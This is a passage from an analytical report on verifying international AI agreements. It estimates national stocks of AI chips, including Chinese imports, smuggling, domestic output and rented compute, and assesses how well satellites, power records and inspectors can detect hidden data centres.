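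Assigning chips to countries is harder than assigning them to owners. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, many of which presumably assemble servers for other companies. Nvidia estimates that end users in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from those customers. Treating billing addresses as destinations would therefore greatly overstate the size of Taiwan's AI programme. Customs records can also mislead, because a shipment may pass through one country on its way to another. Epoch AI began publishing national estimates based on such records in October 2026.

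### What the 20.2 million figure measures

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch's ownership data. They give a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some known and some not.

The world total of about 20 million and the Chinese total of 1.12 million are in H100-equivalents, not numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the world total must be in the same unit. The Chinese total can't be a chip count, because Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million of a single Nvidia model, the H20. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so those purchases fit within 1.12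 million H100-equivalents.

The unit affects the upper bound that Koopmanschap and Barten put on the largest hidden cluster. They suppose that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for, which they use as a rough bound. A million H100-equivalents would be 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s, Blackwell chips worth about 2.5 H100s each, or well over 6 million H20s.

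Epoch AI puts five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch's 850,000 for CoreWeave and 550,000 for xAI gives 15.7 million, so the traced chips seem to belong to these seven American companies. The "other" category includes dozens of smaller cloud firms and many of the "sovereign AI" projects that governments promote. Sovereign AI projects made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customers. Epoch has no comprehensive breakdown of the "other" category by country, which would help planners work out how many states have to join an agreement.

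The Chinese figure covers only some of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* states that the figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It almost exactly equals the sum of Epoch's estimates of about 400,000 H100-equivalents in legal Nvidia purchases, 710,000 from Huawei and a small number from AMD. Epoch has since added smuggled chips as a separate category.

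All these numbers are for the end of 2025 and go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Epoch reported that new computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's own chips, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

For most individual entries, Epoch's 90 percent intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the median. Its corrections also give an idea of the size of the error. When Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had deployed, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. After getting better information about which TPU models Google was buying, Epoch raised its estimate of their computing power by 36 percent, but its estimate of their number by only 5 percent. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had in effect counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which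 had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the total. The error was nearly as large as Epoch's whole figure for China.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts the export of its best AI chips to China, so some arrive illegally. In CNAS (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first careful public estimate of how many, partly by multiplying the number of sellers in the Chinese black market by the number of chips each one sells. Their median was about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90 percent range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. At the median, smuggling supplied 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

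The range is so wide because nobody knows well how many sellers there are or how many chips each one sells. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses much of this method, allows for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low ends gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

Epoch also listed alleged cases in which chips left the legal supply chain. These total about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though in the indictment they explicitly place only $510 million worth in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent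 of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Estimating total smuggling from alleged cases requires a guess about how much goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists find about 25 percent of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the alleged cases were real, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and a rate of 10 percent would imply 2.8 million. After discounting doubtful cases and combining the result with the black-market estimate, Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

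The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 for the same period, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its agreement with Epoch's estimate is only limited support for either, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch took much of its black-market model from the same source. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also treats CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although some were older A100s and Epoch converts the CNAS estimate to only about 103,000. When the Supermicro prosecution became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000. The estimate therefore depends partly on enforcement effort, and a year with few prosecutions could mean less smuggling or just less enforcement.

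### Chinese production

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and outsiders disagree about how many it makes. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 150,000 of the 910B model and 650,000 of the newer 910C. The investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascends in total, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and converts the result to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. At Epoch's conversion rates, Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000, below that range. The range therefore reflects uncertainty in the estimate Epoch chose more than the disagreement between analysts.

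The estimates for 2024 have changed too. An earlier Epoch AI article cited a report that Huawei had made 200,000 of its 910B chips that year, but Epoch now uses a figure of about 400,000.

Estimating chip output from factory capacity requires knowing the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a plant starts enough wafers for a million chips, a yield of 30 percent gives 300,000 working chips and a yield of 50 percent gives 500,000, but the plant would look the same in satellite images. This method also misses imported parts. Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei obtained logic chips from TSMC and memory from abroad, so its output could exceed what Chinese factories alone could support.

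Smaller Chinese designers can be easier to count if they are publicly listed and report their sales. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch used the company's revenue figures to exclude about 7,000 cheap chips meant for small devices, leaving about 110,000 AI chips. Epoch's estimate for 2024, about 25,000, is consistent with press reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought about 20,000 chips. Observers believe ByteDance was Cambricon's largest customer, which accounted for 79 percent of its revenue. Analysts would lose these company disclosures first if Beijing made chip sales a state secret. ChinaTalk's total for Huawei and nine other Chinese designers is 904,000 H100-equivalents to date, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

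### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. As of early 2026, American export rules generally allowed them to rent computing from foreign cloud providers, with some restrictions on users and uses. ChinaTalk estimates the rented capacity at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than any other source of Chinese compute. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate also includes a guessed multiplier for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

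An agreement would have to specify whether chips are counted by owner or by user. Epoch AI counts a chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia as belonging to an American company, whoever uses it. Counting by owner would miss most of the compute ByteDance can use, but counting by user would require the cloud companies' customer records. In September 2026 Epoch began estimating who uses compute, but so far only for five American developers.

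Chinese developers can probably use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a developer can keep the whole run inside one foreign data centre and wait a fraction of a second longer for progress reports. However, the provider or its government can cut off access to rented chips, so a planner worried about a sudden breach of an agreement might reasonably count a rented chip as less than an owned one.

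### Old chips and late ones

AI chips last perhaps three to six years, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract those that have failed or been retired. This hardly affects the global total, because most of the chips are new. According to Epoch, the global stock tripled in 2025, and the capacity added that year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. If the stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, only about 1.7 million chips were from before 2024. If all of those had failed or been retired, the total would be 9 percent too high.

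Chip failure matters more for a country that cannot easily buy replacements. Nearly half of China's legal imports, measured in H100-equivalents, date from before the end of 2023. Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it isn't clear how well anyone else can repair them. Under an agreement, a state would also have a reason to declare working chips dead, so the other side would probably want to see the declared chips destroyed.

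Delays also make the count too high. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to an assembler, and the chip may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later. A stock that triples in a year grows by about 32 percent a quarter, so if installation lags sales by a quarter, a count of sales will exceed the working stock by the same percentage.

### How export rules change the record

Each time the United States tightened its export rules, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that met them, which left a clear record of legal sales. ChinaTalk gives these estimates of Nvidia's sales to China, based on Epoch's data.

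| Chip | When China could buy it | Number sold to China | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so the estimate that China bought 10 to 20 percent of them is a guess. Analysts can estimate China's H20 purchases fairly well from Nvidia's H20 revenue, because nearly all H20s went to China.

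That advantage may be ending. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that on December 8, 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of the H200 to China. Nvidia had shipped none there under the new licences by January 2026. The H200's performance is almost ten times the existing export threshold, according to IFP, an American think tank. Nvidia also sells the H200 outside China, so outsiders would again have to guess the Chinese share. 100,000 H200s match about 670,000 H20s in arithmetic speed, so even a modest error in that share would be large in H100-equivalents.

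Bans also move demand to channels that are harder for analysts to track. When the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, smuggling became more attractive, and the *Financial Times* reported that over a billion dollars' worth of banned chips reached China in about three months. An analyst following only legal sales would have missed these chips and seen China's purchases collapse.

A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have produced better data. It capped how much compute most countries could import, which would have required official national tallies, but CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) records that the government rescinded it. That May the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those shipments go ahead, the Emirates could soon hold a stock comparable to China's, and an agreement between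 only the United States and China would leave that stock out.

### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a fast, imprecise kind) by an H100's. This is a sensible default, though Epoch calls it an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper.

Chips rarely run near their peak speed. Well-tuned training runs reach perhaps 35 to 50 percent of it and badly tuned ones 10 to 20 percent, depending on the software, the memory and the links between chips. If two states each owned a million H100-equivalents but one ran them at 40 percent and the other at 20, an agreement for equal stocks would give the first state twice the computation of the second. This is a particular worry with Huawei's chips, because outsiders have had little chance to test their real performance. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed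 for the 910C, so Epoch assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. If the chip were no faster at 8-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit, its estimated contribution in 2025 would fall from 460,000 H100-equivalents to 230,000.

Official declarations would not necessarily help, because a compute total is ambiguous unless it specifies the arithmetic precision. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (1 petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.8 million if he meant 8-bit.

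The H20 is the best example of a chip whose usefulness is poorly measured in H100-equivalents. It has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, but Nvidia gave it very fast memory, and running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 for inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose would raise China's legal imports from about 460,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. The smaller number is the better guide for an agreement about training, but the larger one is better if the concern is how many autonomous systems or AI assistants for intelligence analysts a state could run at once.

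Newer designs will make it harder to justify counting all AI chips in a single unit. Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, build chips that hold much of their memory on the same silicon as the logic and use no high-bandwidth memory. Their peak speeds are hard to compare with Nvidia's, and a monitor who counts AI chips by tracking shipments from the three makers of high-bandwidth memory would miss these chips.

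A better record would list, for each chip model, the number of chips, their memory size and speed, the speed of their links to other chips, and their measured performance on a few standard jobs. Anyone could then calculate separate totals for training and inference, and recalculate them when methods change. But every extra column would give negotiators something else to argue about, and states and companies would want to keep measured performance secret. A counting rule like the one in SALT II might be a tolerable compromise. The parties would agree on a fixed value for each model, based on the best performance anyone had demonstrated, and apply it to every chip of that model, wherever it was.

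### China's stock, and whether it could support a ratio

Suppose the United States and China wanted to limit the ratio between their stocks of AI chips, much as the Washington Naval Treaty did with battleships. The table adds up the ranges for China's stock at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The smuggling figures are from Epoch and the others are from ChinaTalk.

| Source of compute | Low | Central | High |
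|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 463,000 | 570,000 |
| Domestic output | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total | 1,845,000 | 3,053,000 | 5,070,000 |

Adding all the low values and all the high values exaggerates the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction. If the four errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.4 to 4.3 million. They probably aren't fully independent, because a Chinese firm that fails to smuggle chips may rent them instead, and a mistake in the unit would affect all four estimates. ChinaTalk gives a total of 2.8 million and a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which almost exactly matches the sums of its low and high values. A companion article reached a similar total from the compute that China's models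 would need. However, ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, which is much wider than its 90 percent range.

For the American side, take the 15.7 million that Epoch traced to seven companies and ignore the error in it. The American stock is then somewhere between 3.1 and 8.5 times the Chinese one. (If the rented chips all belong to those seven companies and move to China's column, the range is 2.7 to 8.2.)

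Suppose a treaty limited China to a quarter of the American stock, or 3.9 million. China's central estimate is comfortably below that, but both the wide range and the narrower one include 3.9 million, so the estimates cannot show whether China is complying. The five-to-three ratio that the Washington treaty set between the United States and Japan would allow China 9.4 million, far more than even the high estimate. A limit of one-tenth would allow 1.6 million, and China would be over it on any of these figures. Public estimates could therefore be used to check compliance with a ratio only if it were far from the present one.

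Uncertainty about smuggled and rented chips accounts for nearly four-fifths of the width of the total range. ChinaTalk wants the US government to make cloud companies report their Chinese customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. If those reports fixed the rented figure at exactly 1.026 million, the total would still range from 2.3 to 4.3 million, so China could be above or below the limit of 3.9 million. If investigators also found that the number of smuggled chips matched Epoch's median, the range would narrow to between 2.6 and 3.4 million. That would show that China was within the limit, provided both governments accepted the same conversion for Huawei's chips.

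## Finding data centres from satellites, power use and public records

Inspectors need to know where AI chips are, but sales records may show only that a company bought 100,000 of them. But a large group of chips needs a building that draws a lot of electricity and releases nearly all of it as heat. Much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

The fullest public attempt to find AI data centres this way is a catalogue that Epoch AI started in 2025. In late November 2026 it listed 99 sites, whose computing equipment alone could together draw 15.7 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

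### From a news report to a number of chips

The search for data centres usually starts with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes analysts finding leads in company announcements, newspapers, social media and commercial databases before turning to images. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, the analysts scanned Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because Amazon had used the same design in Indiana. They found other sites by accident, including an Amazon site and a Microsoft site in Ohio that they noticed while looking for a Meta building nearby.

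Searching a whole country with commercial satellite images is expensive for a private group. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives a price of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost over $140 million. Governments with their own satellites are less constrained by these prices.

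In the United States, a developer normally needs an air-quality permit for a data centre's diesel backup generators, and many local governments put the applications online. An application gives the number and power of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. That name may not reveal the developer, since Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that developers often use holding companies to hide their identity for as long as they can. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC.

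In satellite images, analysts look for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges. These features vary between sites. FAS drew its patterns mostly from American sites, and notes that substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors.

The cooling equipment gives the first estimate of size. Analysts work out the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing equipment, and then the number of chips:

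$$\text{IT power}=\frac{\text{cooling units}\times\text{capacity of each}}{\text{cooling overhead}},\qquad \text{chips}=\frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip}\times\text{server overhead}}.$$

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, and the server overhead accounts for the memory, networking and ordinary processors around each AI chip. One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates from these dimensions that the cooling capacity is about 30 megawatts (MW) per tower and 210.5 MW for the building, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is 212 MW by the industry's usual conversion.

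To finish the calculation, suppose the cooling overhead is 1.1, so that the building can supply 191 MW to its computers. If each chip draws 1,000 watts and the server overhead is 1.74, the figure Epoch uses for chips that Nvidia did not make, the building has room for

$$\frac{191{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000\times1.74}\approx 110{,}000\ \text{chips}.$$

Satellite images cannot show which chips a data centre contains. Unless the company has disclosed the type, analysts infer it from the owner and the opening date, allowing three months between a chip's sale and its installation. For example, a Microsoft site that opened in spring 2025 presumably holds Nvidia B200s.

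### How wrong the estimates can be

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that satellite imagery would reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Writing for FAS, an author who had worked on Epoch's catalogue replies that imagery is good enough to estimate capacity broadly and follow construction.

For power, the evidence mostly supports FAS. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling model's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two. In the two cases where Epoch AI later learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and in others they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch tuned it on the reference data. Overall, Epoch judges that an estimate of IT power will be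 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

Heim and Pilz's doubts about chips are better supported. The table shows the five largest sites by power in late November 2026, with the Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia for comparison. The last column is compute divided by power.

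| Site | Chip owner | IT power, MW | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
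| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Suppose satellite images show an unknown site whose cooling equipment implies 100 MW of power. With an error factor of 1.4, the true power is probably between 71 and 140 MW. The site would then hold 34,000 to 67,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are Huawei's, or 88,000 to 173,000 if they are like those at Abilene. An analyst who doesn't know whose chips they are can only say the total is between 34,000 and 173,000, and sharper images of the fans would not narrow that range much. The method therefore works much better on companies whose chip purchases are already fairly well known than on a secret programme.

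### Watching a site in China

The Horinger site is a useful test because its owner has little reason to help foreign analysts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the site's history partly from seven high-resolution images. Contractors began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. By June 2025 the first AI building was complete, and coloured smears over some of its fans showed that they were turning, because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 there was water vapour above some of the first building's cooling towers but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. Two months later the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front of it.

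By August 2026, with a third building running, the site had reached its 170 MW. The northern zone lacked the heavy cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch did not treat it as an AI facility. Analysts forecast the next stages from a local government's completion notice, the time earlier buildings had taken, and the reported occupancy rate for server racks in the area, about 76 percent. They expect 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028.

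These forecasts are probably the most useful part of the catalogue for an arms control planner. Large sites take a year or two to build and become visible when the land is cleared, long before anyone can train a model there. Analysts can also use imagery to check companies' claims. FAS compared public announcements with images of the Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, and found that the official construction timelines were not reliable on their own.

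Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second in early November, at 946 MW. By the end of that month, its listed capacity had risen by 300 MW, and the associated increase in compute was more than four times the total compute at Horinger.

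### What the catalogue misses

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that an earlier version of the catalogue covered 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has since added many sites and estimates that the catalogue covered 46 percent of global AI compute by December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because the world total is also an estimate.

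The other half is not necessarily hidden, because nobody has looked for most of it. Epoch deliberately concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States. An inspector would want to know how likely a site of a given size is to escape a determined search, and Epoch's coverage is a poor guide to that.

Finding a building also does not reveal who is using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper on an earlier Epoch dataset, notes that customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely.

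### Three jobs for an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten ask where enforcement would fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. They start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and divide enforcement into three tasks. Monitors must stop chips in known facilities from being used for forbidden work (preventing escape from the control regime), ensure that new chips go only to monitored facilities (preventing uncontrolled acquisition), and find chips that already exist outside the regime (detecting hidden capacity).

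For each job, they looked for a breaking point, the facility size at which the available methods stop working. They also sorted the measures in eight existing proposals by job and found that the proposals focus most on the first job, with a long list of devices from tamper-proof cameras to cryptographic proofs of what a chip computed.

Monitoring known chips has no obvious point of failure because monitors check each chip separately, and as a last resort they can have the building's power cut. Controlling new chips is also fairly robust because so few factories make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production. A secret chip factory might become feasible if the amount of compute worth hiding became small enough, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not whether the US and Chinese governments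 could convince each other that they were enforcing the rules at home.

Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment that sites of different sizes need. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and usually needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It stands out because it fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

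Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw steady power too. American officials have identified 137 crypto-mining sites in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. Worldwide there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A monitor could investigate those above 10 MW one by one, but investigating all those above 0.1 MW would be a very large job, and the smallest use no more power than millions of ordinary businesses. A foreign monitor would also need the utilities' cooperation to see the records.

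Thermal cameras on satellites can show whether a site is running. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows warm cooling systems and transformers at a crypto mine in Texas. The method's weakness is that an AI site of the same size could produce a very similar image.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Concealment lowers the chances of detection at every size. They say that monitors could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

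### Where the 10-megawatt limit comes from

The 10 MW limit is based largely on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program designed to recognize data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

No site in the sample was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results are equally consistent with a detection limit of 4 MW or 9 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW also calls for caution. Finding 20 sites out of 20, for instance, would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86 percent.

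Any test of this kind is also limited to data centres that somebody has already found, because the researcher has to know where they are to check the program's answers. The sites an inspector would worry about are likely to be less conspicuous.

Other evidence partly supports a limit in this region. Large ground-mounted cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so smaller sites tend to lack the most distinctive outdoor equipment. But Epoch AI describes a standard Amazon design that has no obvious outdoor fans and can still house tens of thousands of chips. Analysts recognize these buildings because Amazon has built so many, and they might well overlook a single one built by someone else.

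False alarms are also a problem. If a country had 500,000 buildings of a plausible size and a program mistook one ordinary building in a hundred for a data centre, it would produce 5,000 false leads to check, even if the country had no data centres. Ten megawatts is best understood as the size above which a satellite search is promising, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may already do better.

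The limit in H100-equivalents also depends on the chips. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents, and at Abilene's about 12,400. The number will rise as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW at the site in 2028. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold nearly 23,000 and would look the same from the air.

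### The gap between visible sites and forbidden ones

How much the limit matters depends on what an agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the strictest proposals. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI much smarter than humans, and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop such development. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

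The drafters chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover models that already exist.

A cluster of 16 chips is 625 times smaller than the 10,000-chip clusters that satellites can find fairly reliably, and it draws about as much power as a few electric heaters. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the two thresholds, assuming as before that each chip averages 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second. The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's rough rule of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

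| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 16 | 16 kW | Probably nothing | 18 days | 5 years |

The factor of 625 overstates the problem for the outright ban. Someone with 16 chips would need five years to exceed 10^24 FLOP, by which time many of the chips might have failed. But about 80 chips could do it in a year, and 1,000 could do it in a month. To enforce the ban, monitors would therefore have to find sites roughly 10 to 125 times smaller than the ones satellites can reliably pick out. The cap of 16 makes more sense for enforcing the lower threshold, since 16 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks.

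The available methods are far better suited to verifying higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in other proposals, two of which, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to reach that limit. For now, satellites could give useful assurance about compliance with such a ban, but not about the smaller sites that both proposals would also license. As algorithms become more efficient, however, negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold towards the range where satellites can't verify compliance.

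### When one training run uses several sites

All these calculations assume that a training run happens in one place. Epoch treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not they are networked together, but developers can spread a run over greater distances. In one common approach, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites share updates only occasionally, so they don't need very fast links.

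Ten sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each would have the same combined speed as one site of 10,000, but none would have the cooling towers that reveal a large site. Splitting a training run across them would lose some efficiency, but even at half the speed they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days instead of three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies the growing success of training across multiple sites as a difficulty for any search for large clusters.

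The biggest training run can therefore now use more compute than the biggest site contains. It can also use less, because the owner of a large data centre may divide it among many customers and jobs. To estimate the largest possible run, a planner has to add up all the compute that one organization could connect, which depends on ownership and contracts that photographs don't show.

Dividing a forbidden project among small sites creates new risks for whoever is running it. Each site needs a lease, a power supply and staff, and must exchange data with the others. If a monitor had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing each of ten sites, it would have a 65 percent chance of noticing at least one. The real chances are unknown, and finding one site would not necessarily lead the monitor to the other nine.

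### Adding informants and inspectors

Few people who propose AI agreements would rely on satellites alone to find data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible within a year, but say imagery is unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres and may not reliably distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. They add ground-sensing methods that agencies already use to detect underground construction. Baker and colleagues would use images to identify suspect sites and then send inspectors. They would also question suppliers, since a data centre needs many specialized components besides chips and the firms that sell them keep records.

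Scher and colleagues rely on a similar mixture of methods for their low thresholds. Intelligence and police agencies in the member countries would trace chips through supply chains and mandatory reports, monitor power consumption, protect whistleblowers and carry out short-notice inspections. Domestic police are an important addition because they can search a country far more thoroughly than a foreign satellite can, but they help only if their government sincerely wants to comply.

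Satellite photographs and Penkovsky's reports both helped to correct the missile gap estimates, which offers some support for combining sources. Someone who has worked at a hidden AI site could also report what it is for, which no image reveals. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these sources also weaken as sites shrink, because a small facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. Nobody has published even a small test like Clymer's of how often whistleblowers or supplier records reveal hidden sites, so the claim that they would close the detection gap is plausible but unmeasured.

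Time might help monitors more than any new sensor would. If governments controlled the supply of new chips, monitors would need to search only for chips that had gone missing before the agreement began. This hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out, because nobody could replenish it. The early years would be the most dangerous because the hidden chips would be newest and monitors would have had the least time to look for them.

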